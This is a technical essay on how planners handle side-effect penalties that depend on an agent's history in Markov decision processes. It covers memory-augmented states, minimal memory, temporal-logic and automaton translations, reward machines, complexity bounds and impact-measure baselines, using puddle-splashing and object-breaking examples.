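# Side-effect penalties that depend on history: what it costs a planner to make them Markovian

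## Why some side-effect penalties depend on history

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that computes which actions an agent, such as a robot, should take to carry out a task at the least cost. A planner works from a model of the world, and the people who write the model leave things out. If the model omits rugs, a robot may dirty one while pushing a box across a room by the shortest route. Dirtying the rug is a side effect, which is a change the agent causes that is not part of its task. The obvious remedy is to add a penalty for it to the costs the planner minimises.

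Side-effect penalties are harder to plan with when they depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, people may tolerate a car that splashes them once but not one that splashes them every morning. Standard planning methods assume that the penalty for a step depends only on the current state and action. A designer can satisfy that assumption by adding the relevant history to the state, but this makes the planning problem larger, sometimes too large to solve.

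### Markov decision processes

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. (Costs are rewards with the sign reversed.) The name refers to the Markov property, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states as follows: the current state and action contain all the information needed to predict the next state and reward. One run of the agent produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$ A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and a stationary policy chooses by the present state alone. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

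$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \ldots \mid s_0 = s\,\right]$$

Take the first reward out of this sum. What remains is an average over the possible next states $s'$, and for each of them one needs the expected reward from $s'$ onwards, given that the agent came there from $s$. Here the Markov property does its work. What follows $s'$ does not depend on how the agent got there, so the condition "came there from $s$" drops out and the remainder is simply $V^{\pi}(s')$. The result is the Bellman equation:

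$$V^{\pi}(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

To find the best achievable value $V^*$, one replaces $\pi(s)$ with the action that maximizes value. A model with $N$ states then has $N$ unknowns, however long the run. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, credit Bellman with the result that some stationary policy does at least as well as every other policy. A planner in an MDP can therefore ignore the past without losing value.

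If the reward depends on the past, the condition no longer drops out. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with two states, $s_0$, where a proposition $p$ is false, and $s_1$, where it is true. In $s_0$ the agent has two actions, which lead to $s_1$ with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5. In $s_1$ it can stay or go back. It earns a reward only the first time $p$ is true. Let the reward be 1 and the discount factor 0.9. For an agent that keeps trying the better action, $s_0$ is worth about 0.82 before the first success and nothing afterwards. The Bellman equation gives $s_0$ a single value, which can't be right in both cases.

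### Penalties on whole trajectories

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), an overview of the field, defines negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. Its examples include a self-driving car that does not slow down for puddles and a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning. The objective need not have been wrong in either case, since driving fast through puddles is optimal if only travel time counts. The overview classifies side effects by seven properties, including severity, reversibility and avoidability, but dependence on history is not one of them.

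*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) defines side effects over trajectories, so their penalties can depend on history. A function $N(\zeta, E)$ gives the probability that a negative side effect occurs when the agent follows the trajectory $\zeta$ in the environment $E$. A second function gives the penalty, which depends on the trajectory and on how much the user tolerates. A Markovian side effect is a special case that shows immediately after an action, so a trajectory of one state and one action is enough to determine it.

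A class of trajectory penalties between the special case and the general one causes no difficulty, because each is a sum of penalties that depend only on the state and action at a single step. If every splash adds a penalty of 5, for example, the total depends on everything the car did, but the planner can add each 5 at the step where the splash happens. The difficulty arises when a penalty cannot be written as such a sum. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method of learning penalties from feedback cannot handle this case, because it needs a penalty for each state-action pair.

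Later work has built the general case into the planning problem. The standard way to limit harm is a constrained MDP, which caps the expected sum of per-step costs. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (Low, Kumar and Sanner, 2023) instead classifies each complete trajectory as having no side effect, a mild one or a severe one, and caps the share of trajectories in each bad category. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) classifies trajectories the same way. One of its categories might contain every trajectory in which a car drives fast through puddles at least $k$ times, and the paper notes that there are too many such trajectories to list.

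### The puddle example

In a small example, a car crosses a 15 by 15 grid to reach a goal. Each move has a cost of 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed, as in the driving problem of Saisubramanian and colleagues. In their problem, each fast crossing of a puddle adds a penalty of 5, or 10 with a pedestrian nearby. In this example, the first two fast crossings carry no penalty, and the third triggers a one-time penalty of 10.

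No assignment of penalties to single steps gives the same total. A run with one fast crossing must receive no extra penalty, whichever puddle it is, so the penalty for a fast crossing has to be zero at every puddle. A run with three fast crossings would then receive a total penalty of 0 instead of 10.

Now put the car in front of the last puddle before the goal. Leaving discounting aside, the cost of the next move depends on the number of fast crossings so far:

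| Earlier fast crossings | Fast | Slow | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 2 | fast |
| 2 | 11 | 2 | slow |
| 3 or more | 1 | 2 | fast |

In the last row, the car has already incurred the penalty and can incur no further penalty. The car is in the same cell in every row, so a rule based only on position must give the same answer for all of them and is wrong for at least one.

The loss from ignoring the count depends on how often each row occurs. Suppose the car reaches the last puddle after exactly two fast crossings in a fraction $q$ of its runs, and after none or one in the rest. On average, always driving fast at that puddle costs $1 + 10q$, always driving slowly costs 2, and a rule that uses the count costs $1 + q$. At $q = 0.1$, both position-only rules cost 2, while the rule with the count costs 1.1. The gap between the better position-only rule and the rule with the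 count is largest at this value of $q$, shrinks on either side, and is zero when $q$ is 0 or 1.

At the two end points, the car has a fixed start and perfectly reliable moves, so it always arrives with the same count. If its only route leads through three puddles, it can drive fast through the first two and slowly through the third, at a cost of 4 for the crossings, and no rule does better. The best policy doesn't need history here, even though the penalty depends on it. The rows of the table differ because of chance. In the grid problems of Srivastava and colleagues, every move slips to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.1, so two runs of one policy can reach the same cell by different routes, with different counts. Several possible starting points would have the same effect.

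If the state includes the number of fast crossings, the puddle penalty becomes Markovian, because it then depends only on the present state and action. Whether a penalty is Markovian therefore depends on the state representation. Srivastava and colleagues note that the car's state representation is Markovian for navigation but not for splashing. *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation* (2025) gives a similar proof for a robot that earns a reward when it newly reaches a certain region. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. If the robot goes back and reaches the region again, the state and action are the same as before but the reward is different, which contradicts the assumption. Adding one remembered quantity to the state, enough to tell whether the region is new, removes the contradiction.

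Every penalty becomes Markovian if the state contains the entire trajectory, but the model is then useless because hardly any state would occur twice. The minimum history the state must include depends on why the penalty is history-dependent.

### Three sources of history dependence

Sometimes a penalty depends on history only because the model omits a feature of the present state, which then has to be inferred from the past. In the box-pushing problem of Srivastava and colleagues, the agent can wrap the box in a protective sheet, at a cost of 5, and then push it over the rug without harm. The state features they list are the positions of the agent and the box, whether the agent is pushing, and the type of surface, but not whether the box is wrapped. With those features alone, the same push over the same rug does damage in one run and none in another, depending on whether the agent wrapped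 the box earlier. A person who labels the agent's actions as harmful or harmless will then seem inconsistent. Since the wrapping is observable, adding a yes-or-no feature for it removes the dependence on history.

A penalty can also depend on history through an amount that builds up over the run. The current state of the world may not reveal this amount. For example, a wet street doesn't show how often each car splashed. Such amounts take several forms, some easier to remember than others. Low and colleagues use two counts. In a navigation task, the agent can spend one time step in a dirty zone without consequence, but two or three steps are a mild side effect and four or more are a severe one. In a heating task, one of the rooms is a server room, which the designer doesn't know, and the same thresholds apply to *consecutive* steps above 21 °C. The first count can only rise, while the second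 resets to zero whenever the room cools to 21 °C or below.

Penalties that depend on a fraction are harder to track. In the driving task of Srivastava and colleagues, a mild side effect occurs when the car drives fast through puddles for more than 25% of its route. The planner must track both the number of fast puddle steps and the length of the route so far, and it can't determine whether the side effect occurred until the run ends, since a long dry stretch can still bring the fraction down. In their box-pushing task, the side effect is mild if up to 25% of the rug's area is dirtied and severe beyond that. The planner must remember which parts are dirty, because a second pass over the same spot adds nothing to the total, and a set of dirty places has far more possible values than a count. Other penalties depend on elapsed time. Thiébaux and colleagues describe a care robot that is rewarded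 if a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours and penalized if the patient takes a second one within that time, so it must track the time since the last pill.

The remaining source of history dependence is comparison with a baseline. An impact measure is a general penalty for changing the world, which a designer can use without knowing in advance what might get damaged. It usually penalizes the agent for the distance between the actual state and a baseline state. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) lists the common baselines: the starting state, the state that would now obtain if the agent had never acted, and a stepwise version that compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. With the second baseline, if the agent has moved a vase and the weather has since changed, the present state alone does not show where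 the vase would be if the agent had never acted, so the penalty depends on history.

### The size of the written problem

Enlarging the state makes the problem bigger, but how much bigger depends on its representation. Complexity theory measures an algorithm's running time against the length of its input. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) stress in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that this length is the size of the representation, not the size of the system it represents.

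A flat model lists every state. With $N$ states and $M$ actions, it contains a table of $N \times N \times M$ transition probabilities. The car has 450 states (225 cells at two speeds) and eight actions (four directions at two speeds), so its table has 1.62 million entries. A factored model lists features and specifies how each feature's next value depends on a few others. In general, $N_e$ features with $N_s$ values each describe $N_s^{N_e}$ states (*What type of inference is planning?*, 2024). If the car had to remember which of thirty puddles it had splashed in, thirty yes-or-no features would be enough, and they would describe more than a billion combinations.

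An algorithm is polynomial if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, and a problem is tractable if such an algorithm solves it. For a flat MDP, this allows time polynomial in $N$, $M$ and the number of bits in the probabilities and rewards. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) explains that an algorithm whose running time grows with the logarithm of the largest reward is polynomial, but one whose time grows with the reward itself is not, because a million takes only about twenty binary digits to write. Littman and colleagues turn the Bellman equations into a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, with one variable per state and one constraint per state-action pair. Known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, so flat MDPs are tractable. For a factored model with $n$ yes-or-no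 features, "polynomial" means polynomial in the length of the feature descriptions. The same linear program would have up to $2^n$ variables, and writing it out would take exponential time.

The difficulty is graded using four classes of yes-or-no questions, such as whether some policy reaches a value of at least 100.

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time.
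- PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of working memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME, which some authors write EXP, contains those that an algorithm can solve in time exponential in a polynomial of the input length.

Each class includes the ones before it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that P, NP and PSPACE differ, but nobody has proved it, whereas P and EXPTIME are known to differ. Lusena and colleagues therefore distinguish PSPACE-hard problems, which are apparently intractable, from EXPTIME-hard problems, which certainly are. Considering only yes-or-no questions loses little, because one can find the best value to any desired accuracy by repeatedly halving the interval that must contain it.

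The decision problem for flat MDPs is P-complete (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987). For succinctly written MDPs, Lusena and colleagues show that even approximately optimal policies are EXPTIME-hard to find. Complexity often jumps this way when a short description stands for an exponentially large structure, but the size of the structure does not by itself prove hardness. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) studies MDPs with a time limit written in binary, which also unfold into exponentially large MDPs. This problem is EXPTIME-hard too, but the unfolded MDP consists of many small layers, so the usual argument from short descriptions does not carry over directly and the hardness had to be proved separately. Likewise, a penalty that blows up the state space is not necessarily intractable; intractability has to be proved for that kind of penalty.

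All these classes concern planning, where the model is known and the difficulty is computing a policy. Learning an unknown model is a separate problem, and researchers measure its difficulty by the number of interactions with the environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) warns against reading a hardness result for one problem as applying to the other.

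## Building a state that remembers enough

Standard planning methods work again once the state includes a short record of the past. Call this record the memory, $m$. It has a starting value $m_0$, and a fixed rule $f$ updates it at every step from its old value, the state, the action and the next state:

$$m' = f(m,s,a,s')$$

In the puddle example, $m$ is the number of fast crossings so far, and $f$ adds one when the car drives fast through a puddle.

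A memory is sufficient if it always determines the penalty. Let $C(h,a)$ be the penalty for taking action $a$ after the history $h$, where $h$ ends in state $s$ and the updates along $h$ have produced the memory value $m$. The memory is sufficient if some function $c$ satisfies

$$C(h,a) = c(s,m,a)$$

for every history that can occur. If the penalty depends on the whole run, as with a limit on the fraction of the route, the model can charge it on the step that ends the run.

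### The augmented model

The augmented model is an MDP whose states are the pairs $(s,m)$. It has the same actions as the original model, and its transition probabilities are

$$T'((s,m),a,(s',m')) = \begin{cases} T(s,a,s') & \text{if } m' = f(m,s,a,s') \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward is $r'((s,m),a) = r(s,a) - c(s,m,a)$. The world state $s$ changes exactly as before, and the memory $m$ updates deterministically from it. In the two-state example of Thiébaux and colleagues, one extra bit of memory is enough. It records whether the agent has already earned the reward, which splits $s_0$ into two states with separate values.

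An optimal policy for the augmented model is also optimal for the original problem, even compared with policies that use the entire history. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) proves this for rewards, and the same argument applies to penalties.

Each history of the original model corresponds to exactly one history of the augmented model. Because $f$ is deterministic, the original history determines every memory value, and deleting those values from the augmented history gives back the original. If the agent takes the same actions in both models, matching histories have the same probability, since each probability is a product of the same factors $T(s,a,s')$, and they earn the same reward at every step. Any policy for one model therefore translates into a policy for the other with the same value.

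Now let $\sigma$ be any policy for the original problem, however much history it uses. The augmented model is an ordinary MDP, so by Bellman's result it has a stationary policy $\pi^*$ that does at least as well as every other policy, including the translation of $\sigma$. Writing $V'$ for values in the augmented model, we get

$$V^{\sigma}(s_0) = V'^{\,\sigma}(s_0,m_0) \le V'^{\,\pi^*}(s_0,m_0) = V^{\pi^*}(s_0)$$

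To follow $\pi^*$ in the original world, the agent updates $m$ as it goes along and looks up the action for the current pair.

Since matching histories have equal probabilities, the augmented model also preserves the share of trajectories in each category. It therefore works for the caps that Low and colleagues impose on mild and severe side effects. Under a cap, however, the best policy may have to choose some actions at random to use up exactly the share of bad trajectories that the cap allows.

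### The smallest sufficient memory

Many memories are sufficient for the same penalty, including the full trajectory. We can find the smallest by grouping histories. Two histories that end in the same state belong to the same group exactly when every possible continuation brings the same penalties after both, because the planner then gains nothing by distinguishing them.

Remembering which group a history belongs to is enough to compute later penalties. All histories in a group have the same penalty for the next action, because a single action counts as a continuation. The group can also be updated without the full history. If two histories in one group are extended by the same action and next state, the longer histories also share a group, because any difference that separated them would also have separated the shorter ones.

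No smaller memory is enough. Suppose some memory had the same value after two histories that end in the same state but belong to different groups. Because the groups differ, some continuation leads to different penalties after the two histories. But $f$ receives the same inputs along that continuation in both cases, so the memory values stay equal and $c$ gives equal penalties throughout, which is a contradiction. In automata theory, this argument is known as the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

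The puddle rule has four groups, for zero, one, two, and three or more fast crossings. The penalty falls due on the third fast crossing, so the first three groups differ in how many more crossings trigger it. A count of zero needs three more, a count of one needs two, and a count of two needs one. Counts of three or more belong together because the penalty cannot recur.

The definition considers only continuations that are possible in the model. On a one-way street with two puddles, the car can never incur the penalty, so a single memory value is enough. A planner can discover this only by looking ahead along the street, which takes time. Thiébaux and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard, blind minimality. A blind-minimal model is the smallest that a planner can build without examining states beyond those its search has reached. *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo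 and Patrizi, 2018) describes it as merging two states only if their rewards agree in every conceivable future, including futures that cannot happen. On the one-way street, a blind-minimal model would still count the puddles.

A good policy may need less memory than the model does. At the last puddle before the goal, the car should slow down only if it has made exactly two fast crossings, so one yes-or-no fact is enough to choose its action there. But the planner still needs all four values to compute the penalties that determine that choice.

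### How large the augmented model becomes

If the actions specify the car's speed, the 15 by 15 grid has 225 states, one for each cell. The table shows how three penalties affect that number.

| Penalty | Memory | Memory values | Augmented states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third fast crossing | Number of fast crossings, capped at 3 | 4 | 900 |
| Fast through puddles on more than 25% of a route of up to 40 steps | Running value $4f - t$ | at most 161 | at most 36,225 |
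| Once for each of 20 breakable objects | Set of objects already broken | 1,048,576 | up to 235,929,600 |

For the 25% rule, the planner only needs to remember $4f - t$, where $f$ is the number of fast crossings and $t$ the number of steps, because $f/t$ exceeds 1/4 exactly when $4f - t$ is positive. This number rises by 3 at each fast crossing and falls by 1 at every other step. On a route of up to $H$ steps, it stays between $-H$ and $3H$, so it has at most $4H + 1$ values. The more obvious choice, storing both $f$ and $t$, has 861 possible values for up to 40 steps.

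Grouping histories by their continuations reduces the number of memory values further. Once the running value has reached 40, too few steps remain to bring it back to zero, so all values from 40 upwards can share one memory value, "penalty certain". Once it has fallen to −30, at least 30 steps have gone by, and the remaining ten can raise it only to zero, so all values from −30 downwards can share another, "penalty impossible". With the 69 values in between, that makes 71. This assumes that the model doesn't have to enforce the 40-step limit itself; if it does, it must also store the time. If the route can be any length, no finite memory is enough, because for any two running values, some number of further steps can lead to a penalty from one but not the other.

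The breakable objects require much more memory. Suppose that an object breaks the first time a robot enters its cell, that the model's state does not show which objects are broken, and that the penalty applies once per object. The memory must record which objects are broken, not just how many, because a second visit to the same object adds no penalty. If the robot can return to every object, the memory needs a different value for each set of broken objects. For any two sets, the robot can go to an object that belongs to only one of them, and the penalties will differ. The memory therefore has $2^n$ values for $n$ objects. Hardness proofs address whether a cleverer planner could avoid handling all these sets.

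For the puddle rule, the flat transition table grows from 405,000 entries to 6.48 million, but most of the new entries are zero because each pair $(s,m)$ has only as many successors as $s$ had. In a factored model, the 20 objects add only 20 yes-or-no features. Each feature has a one-line update that marks the object as broken if it was already broken or if the robot has just entered its cell.

### Computing the memory from a formula

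In these examples the right memory was easy to find by hand. Bacchus and colleagues note that finding it generally takes considerable cleverness, especially if the memory has to be small. In their method, the designer writes the reward or penalty as a formula, and an algorithm works out what the state must remember.

The formulas belong to a past-tense temporal logic, in which a formula is true or false of a history as judged at its last state. The formula $\ominus\varphi$ ("previously $\varphi$") is true if $\varphi$ held one step ago. $\mathsf{O}\varphi$ ("once $\varphi$") is true if $\varphi$ holds now or held at some earlier step, and $\varphi\,\mathsf{S}\,\psi$ ("$\varphi$ since $\psi$") is true if $\psi$ held at some point and $\varphi$ has held ever since. The penalty applies at every step where its formula is true. For instance, $G \wedge \neg\ominus\mathsf{O}G$ is true only the first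 time that $G$ holds. The formula

$$\mathit{splash} \wedge \ominus\mathsf{O}(\mathit{splash} \wedge \ominus\mathsf{O}\,\mathit{splash})$$

is true at the third fast crossing and at every later one. To restrict it to the third, one adds the negation of the same pattern with one more level of nesting.

Bacchus and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with the formula $Q \wedge \ominus\ominus P$, which is true when $Q$ holds now and $P$ held two steps ago. Let $Q$ mean that the car is at a puddle and $P$ that it is moving fast. The penalty then applies when the car is at a puddle and was moving fast two steps earlier, perhaps because braking takes two steps. These two propositions give four base states. Suppose that each can follow any other.

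The algorithm works backwards by regression. Regressing a formula through a state $s$ gives the condition that must have held one step earlier for the formula to be true in $s$. If the car is at a puddle, regressing $Q \wedge \ominus\ominus P$ gives $\ominus P$; otherwise the formula is false, whatever happened before. Regressing $\ominus P$ gives $P$, which can be read from the state at that time, so the process ends.

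Every state must therefore record whether the car was moving fast one step ago, since the next step may bring it to a puddle. A state at a puddle must also record whether the car was moving fast two steps ago, because the penalty there depends on it. The two base states away from puddles get two versions each and the two at puddles get four each, for a total of 12 augmented states.

The full algorithm has three phases:

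1. For each base state, it collects the formulas that might matter to future rewards.
2. It builds the augmented model forwards from the starting states. Each new state gets a label that lists which of the collected formulas are true of its history.
3. If necessary, it merges states that no continuation separates, using a variant of the standard method for minimising automata.

The simplest choice for the first phase is to collect every subformula of the penalty formula. In the example, the algorithm then also records the speed from two steps ago when the car is away from a puddle, and it builds 16 states, which the third phase reduces to 12. In general, formulas of total length $L$ give each base state at most $2^L$ labels. The alternative is to start from the penalty formula and add only what regression requires. Bacchus and colleagues state that this produces the smallest model directly,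 but the number of rounds in the first phase can be exponential in the length of the formulas, and the sets of formulas can grow double-exponentially. In later experiments, Thiébaux and colleagues found problems with the minimality claim for one of the past-tense translations.

Even the 12 states are needed only because the penalty applies on arrival at a state. If the model applies it to the move into the puddle instead, 8 states are enough, because the state only has to record the speed one step before that move. The penalty is then an average over the possible next states, and that average depends only on the pair $(s,m)$ and the action.

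How much effort to put into making the model small depends on the planner. Thiébaux and colleagues point out that methods that list every state need a small model, even if it takes long to construct. Methods for factored models can use a cruder translation because they can ignore irrelevant features. A third kind of planner searches forward from the starting state and builds only the states it reaches, so a long calculation before the search would waste its main advantage. For these planners, Thiébaux and colleagues wrote the rules as formulas in a future-tense logic and updated them at each step. The updated formulas describe what still has to happen and serve as the memory.

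### Automata for finite runs

Brafman and colleagues first turn the rule into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the run one step at a time, and only then combine it with the MDP. The automaton's state is the memory, and its transition function is $f$.

They start from linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), which describes runs that end, using forward-looking operators such as "next", "until" and "eventually". They also use linear dynamic logic (LDLf), an extension that adds regular expressions and can express more rules. For example, LDLf can express a penalty on every second splash, but LTLf cannot, because it cannot in general distinguish odd counts from even ones. The automaton for this rule needs only three states: an odd number of splashes so far, an even number, and a splash that has just made the number even, which is when the penalty applies. One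 of their own examples is a robot that must get permission each time before it enters a restricted area.

The translation first turns the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same input. Its states are sets of subformulas that the rest of the run must satisfy, so their number can be exponential in the length of the formula. A memory must have a single next value, so the translation then builds a deterministic automaton that tracks the set of all states the nondeterministic one could be in. This can make the number of states doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

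When each of $m$ rules has its own deterministic automaton, the augmented state is $(q_1,\ldots,q_m,s)$. At each step, the world moves according to the MDP, each automaton follows its own transition function, and the agent receives the reward or penalty of every rule whose automaton has reached an accepting state. If a rule should apply only to complete runs, the designer adds a "stop" action that makes a proposition *done* true and requires *done* in the rule.

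The construction allows a rule to be added by attaching its automaton, without changing the others. Brafman and colleagues prove that if each automaton is minimal, so is the combined one, provided that the model keeps the rules' accepting states distinct. The theorem is best read as applying to the reachable states, since two copies of the same rule are always in the same state and most combinations of their states never occur. It also assumes that every input sequence is possible, so a model whose dynamics exclude some sequences may need less memory.

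Minimal automata can still have a very large product. The once-per-object penalty needs one three-state automaton per object, with the states "intact", "just broken" and "broken earlier". Only "just broken" is accepting, so the penalty applies once. The product of twenty of these automata has more states than the 1,048,576 memory values in the table, because it records every possible set of broken objects and whether one of them has just broken.

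### Reward machines

Designers can also specify the automaton directly. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes automata that read events such as "the agent has reached the coffee machine" and output the reward function that applies at that step. A labelling function detects these events from the state, the action and the next state. A reward that depends on the history of world states becomes Markovian when each world state is paired with the machine's current state.

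Their example is an office in which an agent has to fetch and deliver coffee without stepping on decorations and breaking them. The machine has one state for "no coffee yet", one for "has coffee" and a terminal state. Delivering the coffee ends the run with a reward of 1, and breaking a decoration ends it with no reward. The machine can be this small because the run stops at the first side effect. If the run continued and a milder penalty applied once for each broken decoration, the machine would have to record which decorations were already broken.

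An agent that learns by trial and error can learn more from each step if it knows the machine. After a real step from $s$ to $s'$, the agent can calculate the reward and next machine state that would have followed from each machine state, and learn from all of these cases. For the puddle rule, each move of the car would supply four training examples instead of one. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a standard learning algorithm for finite models still converges to an optimal policy with these extra examples, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The method reuses experience across the augmented states but does not reduce their number.

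Reward machines can express only distinctions that a finite automaton can make. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the number of visits to a state as an example of what these machines cannot express. A reward machine can express a capped count, such as "three or more", but not the 25% rule for routes of unlimited length.

One way past this limit is to add registers that hold numbers, but the registers are then part of the memory too. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) translates a formula into a machine whose number of states grows only linearly with the formula's length. The machine's registers store quantities such as the smallest value a signal has had so far, and the reward depends on them. The paper defines the state of the combined model as a pair, the machine state and the world state, and leaves out the registers. But its theorem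 that a Markovian policy is sufficient requires the register values in the state as well, because two runs can reach the same pair with different register values and earn different rewards afterwards. The linear bound therefore doesn't measure the full size of the memory.

### Short formulas that need a large memory

The length of a formula is a poor guide to how much memory it needs. Bacchus and colleagues give the example "$P$ was true $n$ steps ago", which takes $n$ "previously" operators. The agent must remember at which of the last $n$ steps $P$ was true, because each of those values will later determine whether the formula is true. That requires $2^n$ memory values, or 1,048,576 for $n = 20$. In a factored model, $n$ yes-or-no features are enough, and each passes its value to the next at every step.

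Future-tense formulas can need so much memory that even the factored description becomes exponentially long. Suppose that a robot moves between rooms whose numbers consist of $n$ binary digits $b_1,\ldots,b_n$, and that a run incurs a penalty if it ends in a room where the robot has been before. With $\mathsf{F}$ for "eventually" and *last* for a proposition that is true only at the final step, the rule is

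$$\mathsf{F}\Big(\neg\mathit{last} \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n}\big(b_i \leftrightarrow \mathsf{F}(\mathit{last} \wedge b_i)\big)\Big)$$

In words, at some step before the last, every digit of the room number matches the corresponding digit at the end. The formula's length is proportional to $n$, but a deterministic automaton must track the set of rooms visited so far, since any of them could turn out to be the last. The $2^n$ rooms form $2^{2^n}$ possible sets. With five digits, there are 32 rooms and 4,294,967,296 sets. A factored model needs one feature for each room, so its description still grows exponentially with $n$.

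Past-tense logic can express the same rule by listing the rooms: the robot is in room 1 now and was there before, or it is in room 2 now and was there before, and so on. This formula is exponentially longer, and the bound of $2^L$ labels implies that no past-tense formula for this rule can be much shorter. Other rules are exponentially shorter in the past tense. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) notes that the past-tense and future-tense logics on finite runs express the same properties, but neither is always more concise. The worst case may also be uncommon. Brafman and colleagues think the deterministic automaton is usually of manageable size, citing 2005 experiments by Tabakov and Vardi.

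### Sufficient memory and feasible planning

The correctness proof guarantees the right optimum for an augmented model of any finite size, even one too large to solve. For the 20 breakable objects, storing one eight-byte value for each augmented state takes about 1.9 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer can hold. Each additional object doubles the memory needed, so 30 objects need about 1.9 terabytes. Bacchus and colleagues acknowledge that their technique works badly when the penalty requires a lot of history. They attribute this to formulating the problem as an MDP, whether by hand or by algorithm.

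However, planning with the rule can stay in the same complexity class as planning without it, even when the rule's automaton is huge. In classical planning, every action has only one possible outcome, and the planner looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) recall in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* that deciding whether such a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether any run satisfies an LTLf formula. A known translation turns the planning problem into an LTLf formula, so one can add the rule to that formula and ask whether a single run satisfies both. This question is still in PSPACE, even if the rule's deterministic automaton is doubly exponential, because the algorithm can explore the run step by step without building the automaton. It stores only the current state and the subformulas still to be satisfied.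 The argument relies on the planner having to find only one run. When actions have uncertain outcomes, a policy must choose well on every branch, and the choice on each branch may depend on a different memory value.

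## What impact measures have to remember

The rules in the last section each name a particular harm, such as a third splash or a broken object. An impact measure instead penalises any distance from the baseline state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward for a step as

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

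where $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ is the deviation measure, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much the penalty counts against the task. Designers can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately. The baseline determines what the agent must remember during a run. The deviation measure determines how many values the designer or the agent must compute and store to evaluate the penalty.

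### Distance from the starting state

The simplest baseline is the state in which the run began. A plain distance adds up how much each feature $x_j$ of the state has changed since then:

$$d(s_t; s_0) = \sum_j |x_j(s_t) - x_j(s_0)|$$

If every run starts in the same state, $s_0$ is a constant and the planner needs no memory. If runs can start in different states, the agent must remember where it began. Because that value never changes during a run, the augmented model splits into separate copies of the original, one for each starting state, and a planner that knows its starting state has to solve only one copy.

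Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, use the same baseline but measure harm to others instead of change in the world. They assume that other agents will act once the first has finished, and they represent those agents' prospects by value functions $V$ with probabilities $P(V)$. When the run ends in state $s$, the first agent receives an extra reward proportional to

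$$\sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s),\, V(s_0)\big)$$

The agent loses reward if the other agents end up worse off than at the start, and gains nothing if they end up better off. It has to remember only the starting value $V(s_0)$ for each value function. When the other agents act at the same time as this one, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that each follows a fixed policy, which keeps the problem Markovian. If the others adapted to what they had seen, the state would have to include their experience too.

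### Distance from the state that inaction would have produced

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for changes it did not cause. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a clock's moving hands. The usual remedy is to compare the actual state with $s_t^{(0)}$, the state the world would be in at time $t$ if the agent had taken the no-op action $\varnothing$ at every step since the start. How much the agent must remember to make this comparison depends on the role of chance in the environment.

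In a deterministic world, the inaction state depends only on the starting state and the number of steps, so if the start is fixed, the planner only needs to add a clock to the state. A run of up to 40 steps has 41 clock values, so the 225 cells of the puddle grid become at most 9,225 augmented states. A shorter clock often works. If a conveyor belt drops a vase after five steps of inaction and nothing changes afterwards, the clock can stop at five. If nothing in the world moves by itself, the inaction state is always the starting state and no memory is necessary.

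When chance plays a part, inaction could have led to many different states, and the designer has to decide which of them to compare with. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, simulate one run of inaction alongside the actual run, with its own random draws. The memory is the current state $s'$ of the simulated run. It no longer follows a fixed update rule, but the pair $(s,s')$ still behaves as the state of an MDP, with transition probabilities

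$$T'((s,s'),a,(u,u')) = T(s,a,u)\; T(s',\varnothing,u')$$

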